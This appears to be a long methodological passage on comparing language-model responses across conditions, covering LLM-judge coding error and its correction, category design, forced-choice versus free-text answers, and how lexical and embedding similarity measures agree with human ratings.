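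GPT-4o scored about 0.7 whether its prompt contained only the category names, added definitions or gave one example per category. Fine-tuning it on 4,048 human-coded answers raised the score to 0.87 on the remaining 1,024. An older type of classifier that earlier researchers had trained on the same data also outperformed the prompted models, with a median F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.72. But few comparisons of model responses will have 4,000 human codes to train on, and in a study with only 400 responses, people could code them all.

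The prompted models recognised clear reasons such as money, interest and fun, but did very poorly on "other" and "no reason", the survey's counterparts of "no position" and "refusal". GPT-4o returned no category for more than 60% of the answers that people had coded as "no reason". The prompted models also put far too few answers in "other", although it was one of the five most common human codes. These errors changed the overall category shares. The fine-tuned model's shares matched the human ones.

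Kucuk and colleagues found a similar weakness in three models newer than GPT-4o (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview), though newer models probably code better on average. The three models coded 6,858 passages on a seven-step scale and usually agreed. The intraclass correlation of their scores (an agreement statistic for numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 on passages in the two most common categories, but only 0.14 on the hedged passages in the middle of the scale. If an edited system prompt makes a model more cautious, more of its responses will be hedged, and LLM judges code those least reliably.

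Repeating the coding does not reveal errors that recur in every run. In Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, GPT-4.1 read comments about a game from about 10,000 baseball fans and estimated the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. Three runs produced identical estimates for 87% of the fans, and nearly all the others were within one point. But in every run, the estimates averaged about one point below the fans' own ratings.

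### Matching responses to anchor statements

A researcher can also code responses into any number of categories by comparing their embeddings with those of fixed example statements. The researcher averages the embeddings of each category's examples into an anchor and gives each response the category of the nearest anchor. Mjaaland and colleagues did this with 59 examples. When they excluded responses that people had coded as "other", the kappa between their program and the human codes was between 0.74 and 0.83 across several encoders. With those responses included, it fell to between 0.38 and 0.46. Responses coded as "other" have no common meaning for an anchor to capture, and "mixed" and "no position" would probably cause similar trouble. Fine-tuning the encoders on 93 examples raised the lower kappas to between 0.50 and 0.53.

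The higher figures come from an easier task than a new study would face, because the researchers used the human codes to decide which responses to leave out. Without those codes, a researcher would not know which responses belong in "other".

Coding responses with embeddings provides little independent support for a result based on embedding similarity. If the encoder places two responses close together, they will tend to have a low cosine distance and receive the same code. When the codes and the distances both show no difference between two conditions, the same encoder error may therefore explain both results. A human coder or an LLM judge that reads the text provides a better second measure.

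### From codes to a difference between conditions

Once every response has a code, the researcher calculates the share of each category in each condition. *Total variation distance* summarises how far apart the two sets of shares are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

| Category | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| No ban | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |
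| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30. This means that 30% of the responses in one condition would have to change category for the shares to match. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the conditions have no category in common.

The distance does not show which categories changed. Moving 30% of responses from "ban" to "refusal" would also give 0.30, although this is a very different change in behaviour. A study should therefore report the share of responses in each category as well, and calculate these shares for each prompt before pooling them. If a new system prompt makes a model switch from supporting to opposing car bans, and from opposing to supporting school uniforms, the pooled shares of "for" and "against" may stay the same.

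Small samples make the measured distance too large on average. Suppose both conditions have true shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, so the true distance is 0. With 20 responses from each condition, the measured distance will average about 0.15. The average is about 0.21 with ten responses from each, and still about 0.05 with 200. Averaging the distances from many prompts with ten responses each doesn't remove this bias, because an absolute difference is never negative and so the errors can't cancel out.

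A measured distance therefore needs to be compared with the distances that arise from shuffling the condition labels, as in a permutation test. An alternative is the gap between the two kinds of average distance, between-condition minus within-condition, which averages zero at any sample size when the true shares are the same. The gap is on a different scale, though, because in the long run it equals half the sum of the *squared* differences in shares. The shares in the table give a gap of 0.09.

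### How coder error changes the result

Take a codebook with only "ban" and "no ban", and a coder that gets 10% of each wrong. If 70% of the responses in one condition truly favour the ban, the coder finds 90% of those and adds 10% of the other 30%:

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

A true share of 40% becomes 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60%, or 42%. The measured gap is then 24 percentage points instead of 30.

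*Sensitivity* is the share of true "ban" responses that the coder labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of true "no ban" responses that it labels correctly. Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that if a coder has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that factor is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.8. The measured gap is too small but has the right direction as long as the coder does better than chance.

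Coding errors that differ between conditions are more serious because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that exactly half the responses in each condition favour the ban, but those in the second condition are long and give their verdict at the end. The coder mislabels 10% of each category in the first condition. In the second, it mislabels 10% of the "no ban" responses and 30% of the "ban" responses. The measured shares favouring the ban are then 50% and 40%. With enough responses, a permutation test will find this difference highly significant, and collecting more will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

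A much smaller difference in accuracy can reverse the sign of a small measured effect. In Schultzberg's example, an LLM judge grades answers as correct or incorrect with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A change to the system raises the true share of correct answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is three percentage points lower for the new answers, the measured share falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

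Coders do vary in accuracy from one answering model to another. These are Stroligo and colleagues' results on the hardest of their three question sets:

| Answering model | Average reply (tokens) | Replies with no valid option | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33 | 13% | 83% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 36% | 74% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 8% | 71% | 65% |
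| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86 | 24% | 70% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76 | 23% | 69% | 67% |

With about 100 replies per model, each accuracy figure could easily be off by several points. Still, both coders did best on Mixtral, whose replies were less than half as long as those of any other model. A comparison of Mixtral with Gemma would partly measure how easy each model's replies were to code.

### Correcting the shares with hand-coded responses

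If the researcher knows a coder's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first coder above, (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 gives back 0.70. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for LLM judges. One of its examples is a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, which would give a model with no right answers a score of 30%.

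The formula can make a comparison less accurate when researchers estimate the error rates on one condition and apply them to both. In the example with long responses, the first condition's rates would adjust the second condition's 40% to 37.5%. The measured gap would grow from 10 points to 12.5, although the true gap is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. On biology questions, sensitivity + specificity − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the worst case, a shared correction gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates for each model and reporting them with confidence intervals.

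*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the share directly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to survey answers. For the share of one category, the formula is:

corrected share = automatic coder's share in all responses + (human share − automatic coder's share in the hand-coded sample)

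Suppose the second condition has 1,000 responses, and the automatic coder puts 40% of them in "ban". People code a random 100 of the 1,000 and put 49 in "ban", while the automatic coder put 39 of the same 100 there. The corrected share is 40% + (49% − 39%), or 50%. With more than two categories, the researcher repeats this for each one, and the corrected shares add up to 100%.

The method does not assume that the coder is accurate, but its precision depends on it. For a true share of 50%, 100 hand codes alone have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Adding automatic codes for 1,000 further responses reduces this to about 3.5 points if the coder is right 90% of the time. With a coder that is right only 75% of the time, the standard error rises to about 5.2, so the researcher would do better to ignore the automatic codes. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by multiplying the automatic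 coder's contribution by a weight:

corrected share = human share + weight × (automatic coder's share in all responses − its share in the hand-coded sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the hand codes. The data determine the weight, so a poor automated coder has less influence.

*Design-based supervised learning* applies a similar correction to each response. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who use automatic labels in later analyses. Each response gets the value:

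corrected value = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) ÷ probability of hand-coding

The second part applies only to the hand-coded responses, and the others keep their predicted code. In the simplest version, the prediction is the automatic coder's label, with "ban" as 1 and "no ban" as 0. If people code one response in ten, a "ban" response that the automatic coder missed gets 0 + 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. A response it wrongly coded as "ban" gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.1, or −9. These values make no sense for individual responses, but their average over all responses estimates the true share because each hand-coded response stands in for ten. If the people coding find 15 missed "ban" responses and 5 false ones among the 100 they check, the average rises by 10 points, as before.

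This version lets the researcher check difficult responses more often. For example, people might code half of the responses that the LLM judge labelled "mixed" and a tenth of the rest. Every response must have a known chance of selection above zero, so the researcher can't just pick out responses that look suspicious. The researcher can also use the corrected values in a regression that compares conditions while accounting for the prompts.

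In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but regressions that used them without correction produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real collections of about 500 texts each, with 100 hand-coded. In a collection about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate and its estimated category shares were off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed almost all of this bias, and the corrected shares had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand codes alone. In a collection about toxic language, the labels were only 57% accurate and the shares were off by 35 points. The correction again removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, so the automatic labels added almost nothing to the hand codes.

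Comparing two conditions requires enough hand-coded responses from each. If each corrected share has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, the standard error of their difference is about 5 points. This is precise enough to confirm a 30-point gap, but not a 5-point one.

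## How the choice of categories changes the result

Correcting for coder error makes category shares more accurate, but the shares still depend on which categories the codebook contains. Two researchers with different codebooks could code the same responses without error and still disagree about whether two conditions differ.

### Wide and narrow categories

Suppose the codebook for the car question records how strongly each response agrees with a ban:

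| Category | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 50% | 20% |
| Agree | 20% | 50% |
| Disagree | 20% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 10% |

The total variation distance is half of 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.30. If the researcher merges "strongly agree" with "agree", both conditions have 70% of responses in the merged category and the distance is 0. Both results are correct, because responses in condition 2 support the ban as often as those in condition 1 but less emphatically.

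Merging categories can lower this distance but never raise it, because differences in opposite directions cancel and those in the same direction add up. The distance between the same responses will therefore be at least as large under a finer version of a codebook. Some of the extra distance may be noise, since each additional category adds sampling error.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of the categories. Moving 30% of responses from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would still give 0.30. The *Wasserstein distance* measures the average number of steps responses would have to move along the scale. It is 0.30 for the table above and 0.90 for the move from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) uses total variation distance for votes, which have no natural order, and Wasserstein distance for attitudes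 on a five-point scale.

Merging can also change how two models compare. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers then edited the stories in eleven ways, such as changing a trivial detail or retelling the story in the third person, and counted how often the verdict changed.

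Their figures imply that GPT-4.1 changed about 12% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5-72B about 13%. But 72% of GPT-4.1's changes, and only 22% of Qwen's, didn't affect whether the narrator was blamed or cleared. With just those two categories, the rates would be roughly 3% and 10%, and Qwen would look about three times as unstable as GPT-4.1 rather than about equally stable.

### Answers close to a boundary

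Coding can also exaggerate a difference. A codebook might count "A ban would probably help, though much depends on the buses" as "ban" and "A ban might help, though much depends on the buses" as "no position". If every response in one condition resembled the first and every response in the other the second, the distance between the conditions would be 1, the maximum, even though the responses are nearly identical.

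The size of this effect depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose each response has a score from 0 to 100 for its support of the ban, and scores above 50 are coded as "ban". Suppose also that the scores in each condition are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the averages are 52 and 48, about 84% and 16% of responses are coded as "ban", so the distance is 0.68. If the averages are 72 and 68, the same four-point difference gives a distance of almost 0, because nearly all responses in both conditions are coded as "ban".

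A researcher can test for this by recoding the borderline responses under a stricter and a looser rule. In the example with averages of 52 and 48, raising the boundary to 55 would reduce the distance from 0.68 to 0.07. A difference that shrinks this much comes from small changes near the boundary, and the researcher should describe it that way.

A scale without a middle category forces undecided answers to one side or the other. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included it.

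The neutral answers show that the forced ratings were poor evidence of a strong preference. They do not rule out a preference, because developers may have trained GPT-4o to avoid ranking lives. Adding options can change the result in other dilemmas too. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave fifteen models a compromise and a reframed solution alongside the two original choices. The models often chose one of the new options, but rarely when human safety was at stake.

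### Choosing an option or answering freely

Instead of coding free-text responses, a researcher can ask the model to pick a category itself. This forced-choice method is cheaper and needs no coder, but the list of options becomes part of the prompt and may change the model's answer.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test offers two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. They first showed ten models the options without requiring them to choose one. The most compliant model gave a valid answer only 76% of the time, and four models never did. Of 100 sampled invalid replies, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed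 had used prompts meant to force a choice, which would have hidden this behaviour.

They then told GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-4 coded the responses almost without error. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it picked an option but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

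Random instability should have produced some switches in each direction, so the change of setting probably had a systematic effect. Either setting could have distorted the answers. The models may have tended to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposed, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece. The experiment cannot separate the effect of removing the options from the effect of asking for a blog post. Small changes to the prompt produced contradictory positions in free text too, on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

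Forced choice is not a single method, as Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. They gave four models questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect uses of language, and determined each model's answer in five ways:

- *Free generation:* the model answered in its own words, and the researchers judged whether the answer matched the correct option.
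- *String scoring:* they calculated how probable the model found the full text of each option.
- *Label scoring:* they listed the options and compared the probabilities of their letters or numbers.
- *Rating:* the model rated each option on a five-point scale.
- *Embedding similarity:* they compared the embedding of the question with that of each option.

Free generation was the most accurate method for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and label scoring was for the other three models. For text-davinci-002, the best method depended on the kind of question. Embedding similarity generally did poorly, though it compared the options with the question, not with a response. A study that reports "the model's choice" therefore needs to state how the researchers obtained it.

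Newer work suggests that the gap between choosing and writing depends heavily on the task. Ahnert and colleagues had ten open-weight models predict how particular people had answered political surveys, then compared the predictions with the real answers. On three surveys about voting, making the model output a valid option raised macro F1 by 0.15 to 0.24 compared with using the probabilities of the first token. Letting the model write freely and then classify its own text raised it by 0.13 to 0.22. On a survey of attitudes, free text did slightly better than a restricted choice. Free text therefore brought no large gain or loss in accuracy over restricted choice on these surveys, though two equally accurate methods can still disagree on individual answers.

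The format mattered far more when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for moral judgments. Repeating the same prompt changed about 8% of verdicts. Switching between three prompts that all asked for a verdict, but placed the instructions or the explanation differently, changed 22.5% to 28%. When the researchers gave the models only the story and coded the free replies afterwards, the codes differed from the requested verdicts in 51% to 55% of cases. The free replies blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the requested verdicts, and 21% of the free replies gave no verdict.

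Some of that disagreement comes from the coding, since two people agreed on only 66% of a sample that included many ambiguous replies. But coding errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall in blame. The models often offered support and practical advice when nobody asked them to judge, so asking for a verdict appears to have produced much of the blame.

Two response formats can both show a difference between conditions even if a model's positions vary between the formats. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models political questions worded to favour one side or the other. Some versions used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", and others used opposing premises, such as pressure on public services or economic growth. Each model answered both on a five-point scale and in free text. All 40 combinations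 of model, format and type of wording showed a significant difference between the two sides' versions, and 38 still did after the researchers accounted for answers on the same topic being related. A researcher testing whether a new system prompt shifts a model's position can similarly check for the shift in both formats.

Overall scores can be similar even when many individual verdicts change. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases, each as a multiple-choice question and as an open one. The models passed 8 of 42 times with options and 12 of 42 times without, but 16 of the 42 verdicts differed between formats. Ten of these changes favoured the open format and six favoured multiple choice. One case, about a neck injury or spinal disorder, accounts for six of the ten, so this is weak evidence about medical questions in general. Judging the effect of the format also requires knowing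 how many verdicts would change if the models answered again in the same format.

Changing the question format can change models' scores without changing their ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models 150 questions about one day's news, with and without answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. The evidence is less consistent for values and opinions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes that values measured by questionnaire often differ from those in open conversation, while *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the format's effect as disputed.

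### The one-word census

Limiting answers to one word lets a researcher compare models without writing a list of options or coding long responses. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1.0. A program converted the answers to lowercase, removed punctuation, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches.

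The main score, *surprisal*, measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of the other 104 models:

surprisal of an answer = −log₂ [(times other models gave it + 1) ÷ (all answers by other models + number of different answers)]

Suppose the other models gave 832 answers to the tree prompt, 790 of them "oak", and there were ten different answers, including those of the model being scored. After adding 1 to each of the ten counts, "oak" has a surprisal of −log₂(791 ÷ 842), or 0.09 bits. An answer that no other model gave has a surprisal of −log₂(1 ÷ 842), or 9.7 bits, which would be infinite without the added 1. A model's score is the average surprisal of its answers, and each additional bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

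In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" and "hammer" each reached 95%. When the models were asked only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of each category about two decades earlier. In 18 of them, the most common answer made up a larger share of the models' answers than of the students' first answers, with averages of 69% and 36%. The comparison is only approximate because the students had listed as many examples as they could.

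Scores for individual models ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4. A model can score high because it consistently makes unusual choices or because its answers vary widely. Claude Fable 5 chose consistently when asked for a cheese, naming gouda in all eight runs. Phi-4's score fell to 3.32 bits at temperature 0, which suggests that part of its high score came from variation between runs.

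Parikh chose one-word answers partly because of a misleading pilot. The pilot measured how widely embeddings of free-form answers spread, and ERNIE 4.5's verbosity and formatting made it look like the clearest outlier in content. With one-word answers, ERNIE 4.5 scored only 1.38 bits and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

The one-word limit could have created the agreement between models, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and used the first answer the model settled on in each reply. Answers that had dominated with the limit usually still did. "Oak" made up 94% of answers with the limit and 95% without it, and "rose" made up 93% and 85%. Names of people were an exception. The most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

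The ranking of models changed much more. Scores with and without the limit had a rank correlation of only 0.58. Rankings from two random halves of the one-word categories typically correlated at 0.87, so the choice of categories alone is unlikely to explain the lower figure. The census is good evidence that models as a group favour the same answers, but weaker evidence about which model would be most distinctive in ordinary use.

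Small changes to the question can also change the result. "Diamond" made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when an earlier panel of 44 models was asked to name "a precious stone". Exact matching removes doubt about whether two answers are the same, but it cannot show whether the question fairly represents the topic.

### Categories taken from the responses

For longer responses, a researcher can form categories by grouping responses that mean the same thing. One test is *mutual entailment*, which puts two responses in the same group if each entails the other. A response entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A language model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions. "Ban cars from the centre" and "keep cars out of the centre" entail each other, so they go in the same group. "Ban cars because of the fumes" entails "ban cars",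 but "ban cars" doesn't entail "ban cars because of the fumes", so these two go in separate groups.

The shares of the groups then give the *semantic entropy*:

semantic entropy = −sum of (share × ln share) over all groups

If ten responses form groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03, so the responses are as varied as 2.8 equally common answers (e^1.03). *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) uses semantic entropy to measure the diversity of model outputs. Grouping responses by mutual entailment works best for short answers. Two long responses nearly always differ in some detail, so each may end up in its own group even if they take the same position for the same reasons.

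*NoveltyBench* (2025) uses a looser test called *functional equivalence*. Two responses differ if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. People labelled 1,100 pairs of responses this way, and the researchers trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to classify new pairs. The benchmark generates ten responses to each prompt, groups them with this classifier and counts the groups. The classifier outperformed BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore on the remaining 100 pairs, but its accuracy was only 71%.

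An LLM judge can make the same decision from written instructions. Li and colleagues, whose diversity reward relies on such groupings, ask the judge whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information. Under this rule, two responses that support the car ban for different reasons could count as different, even though a codebook of positions would put them in the same category.

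Judges can wrongly merge responses into one category or wrongly split them across categories. *Functional Entropy* (2026) measured both errors for computer code, where running the programs provides a separate check. It treats wrong splits as the safer error because they make a system look more uncertain than it is. That reasoning does not apply to comparing conditions, because a judge that wrongly splits long responses more often than short ones will make the condition with longer responses look more varied even if its ideas are not.

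The order of the responses can also affect the groups. Suppose a judge labels "ban all cars" equivalent to "ban most cars", and "ban most cars" equivalent to "ban many cars", but does not label "ban all cars" equivalent to "ban many cars". A program that compares each response with the first member of each group will make one group if it starts with "most" and two if it starts with "all". Repeating the grouping in several random orders shows how much the groups depend on the order.

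To compare two conditions, the researcher should pool their responses before grouping them. Otherwise, group 1 in one condition may be unrelated to group 1 in the other. Pooling also allows an ordinary permutation test, as long as the judge does not know which condition each response came from.

### The same answer to which question?

A general definition of "the same answer" may not suit every prompt. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2026), Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues define eight types of task, each with its own rule for what makes two responses different. They asked 11 people whether pairs of GPT-4o responses differed in a meaningful way, and compared the majority view with several automatic measures. The table lists five of the eight types. Its last two columns show rank correlations with the majority view for four of them, since the researchers left problem-solving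 out of the test:

| Example prompt | What counts as a difference | Embeddings | NoveltyBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | Nothing, since only one answer is correct | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | Another correct answer | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| "How many divisors does 196 have?" | Another way of solving the problem | not tested | not tested |
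| "Tell me a riddle." | Other creative elements | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | Another view or perspective | 0.79 | 0.51 |

LLM judges that received the rule for each type did better, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94 over all 105 pairs, compared with 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The figures in the table are rough because there were only 15 pairs of each type. The test also favoured the judges somewhat, because many of the pairs came from prompting GPT-4o to vary the feature named in the rule, which would have made those differences easy to find.

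Even the type of task may not determine which definition to use. The car question needs one definition in a study of positions and another in a study of reasons.

### Keeping responses open-ended

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that researchers who use models to simulate public opinion should rely much more on free text. Fixed options can hide views that the researcher did not expect, push mixed opinions into broad categories and leave out the reasoning behind a choice. Of 53 simulation studies they reviewed, 11 included some free text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

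The usual defense of fixed options is that they make responses comparable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test this way. It acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what an open answer would contain, but argues that they allow consistent comparison across millions of responses, and that generating that many long answers would take too much computation.

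Even with free text, a researcher who reports that 70% of one condition's responses and 40% of the other's favour a ban must apply the same definition of "favour" to both. But the researcher can apply that definition after the model has answered, so the categories do not influence the response. If a pilot shows that many responses propose a charge for driving into the centre, the researcher can add a category for it and recode everything. The researcher would have missed that proposal if the model could only choose between "ban" and "no ban".

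A researcher who first codes the responses into narrow categories can merge them later and report the distance at both levels. Starting with broad categories would mean rereading the responses to make finer distinctions.

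## How far the measures agree in published studies

N-grams, embeddings and category coding can give different results for the same responses, either because they measure different things or because one of them is misleading. Telling which explanation is right requires evidence beyond the measures themselves, such as human ratings or sets of responses written to differ in a known way.

In 2020, Tevet and Berant checked measures of diversity against sets of replies whose variety in content they already knew, because they had told crowdworkers whether to write replies with one message or several. People judged this variety much more accurately than the automatic measures did. Tevet and Berant also found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random, mostly changed the form of its responses and had little effect on their meaning. A measure that rises with temperature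 may therefore be detecting only new wording. Later studies have made similar checks on longer chatbot responses, answers to Reddit questions and mathematical solutions.

### Which measures match human ratings

Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate their 90 pairs of responses for overall similarity, meaning and form on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. The table shows the rank correlation between several measures and the average ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sentence matching compares each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other response. The measure in the last row records only whether both responses use lists or neither does.

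| Measure | Correlation with rated meaning | 95% interval | Correlation with rated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response embedding | 0.417 | 0.220 to 0.586 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.462 to 0.722 | 0.263 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.358 to 0.688 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.345 to 0.670 | 0.260 |
| Use of lists | 0.161 | −0.053 to 0.365 | 0.590 |

BLEU did better than embeddings on meaning, which is surprising because a paraphrase can score almost zero on BLEU. The intervals overlap, so another 90 pairs might reverse the order. BLEU can also do well here without being good at recognising paraphrases, because chatbot responses that share a lot of wording usually share content too, and pairs that differ only by a "not" are probably rare.

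Sentence matching and the whole-response measure used the same encoder, so the choice of encoder cannot explain why sentence matching had the higher correlation. Cleaning the text might explain part of the difference, because the researchers removed markup and code blocks before matching sentences or calculating BLEU, but embedded whole responses as the models wrote them. Embedding the cleaned responses as well would show how much the cleaning mattered.

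The raters often disagreed about meaning. The rank correlation between two raters of the same pairs was 0.445 for meaning and 0.688 for form. Averaging three ratings reduces the noise, but if the raters' errors were independent, even a perfect measure of meaning would be expected to correlate at only about 0.84 with these averages. The 0.606 for sentence matching is therefore better compared with 0.84 than with 1.

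Embeddings matched human judgements more closely in another study. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed research topics in groups and wrote proposals. Five experts made pairwise comparisons of how diverse the proposals were, and three embedding measures agreed with them in 81% to 87% of cases. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.417 corresponds to ordering about 64% of pairs correctly, and 0.606 to about 71%. The experts' comparisons drew on more text than a single pair of responses, and the differences may have been larger. The three measures all used embeddings of the same proposals, so their similar results are little more evidence than one result alone.

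Qiu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of whole-response embeddings with two explanations of a "linear graph", a set of points joined in a line. The longer response defines the term correctly, then covers properties, applications and related concepts. The shorter one says that every point has two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example, where the end points have one connection each. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but people rated its similarity 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. The raters disagreed about meaning, giving scores of 4, 3 and 2.

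The researchers chose that pair as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are. In a larger comparison of 500 pairs, cosine similarity between embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.633 with BLEU, 0.636 with ROUGE-L and 0.646 with sentence matching, but only 0.075 with similarity in length and −0.020 with whether the responses matched in their use of headings. Two responses could therefore differ greatly in layout with hardly any effect on their cosine similarity.

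The correlation with BLEU depended on the encoder and fell to 0.559 and 0.482 with two other encoders. It may also be lower among responses to a single prompt, because the 500 pairs came from 50 prompts, and some prompts leave so little room for variation that their responses will score as similar on every measure.

### Putting different measures on one scale

A BLEU distance of 0.9 and a cosine distance of 0.2 are hard to compare because the two measures use their scales so differently. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a normalised score from three average distances:

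N = (random − between) ÷ (random − within)

"Within" and "between" are the within-condition and between-condition distances, with each model as a condition, and "random" is the distance between responses drawn from all prompts and models. N is 1 if two different models are as similar as two responses from one model. It is 0 if they are no more similar than random pairs. The researchers calculated it for 18 models and 279 prompts, with at least 30 responses from each model to each prompt:

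| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Formulaic closing, such as an offer of more help | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Two responses from the same model are more similar than a random pair. When the responses come from different models, about 90% of that extra similarity remains as measured by embeddings, and 34% as measured by BLEU. The researchers conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

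The between-model distance is 74% greater than the within-model distance for embeddings but only 12% greater for BLEU, so embeddings can tell the models apart despite an N of 0.905. N is so high for embeddings because random pairs usually answer different prompts and therefore lie very far apart. Most of the extra similarity between responses to the same prompt comes from their shared topic, whichever models wrote them.

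The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute involves the same baseline problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median distance of about 0.30 between responses that gave different ideas to the same prompt. Replacing 0.895 with 0.30 in the formula would lower N for embeddings from 0.905 to 0.62. The 0.30 comes from another encoder, so 0.62 only illustrates how much the baseline matters.

The score has a different problem with features that hardly depend on the prompt. For example, whether a response ends with an offer of more help depends mostly on the model. Two responses from different models are therefore about as likely to match when they answer the same prompt as when they answer different ones, which brings N close to 0. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such features. They use N to rank measures and report the raw distances beside it. Comparisons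 between two conditions should also include the raw distances, because N alone does not show which of the three distances produced it.

### Opposite trends over the same two years

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models are becoming more alike by comparing models from five open-weight families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-response embeddings, but rose by 9.6% with sentence matching, 3.2% with ROUGE-L and 1.2% with BLEU.

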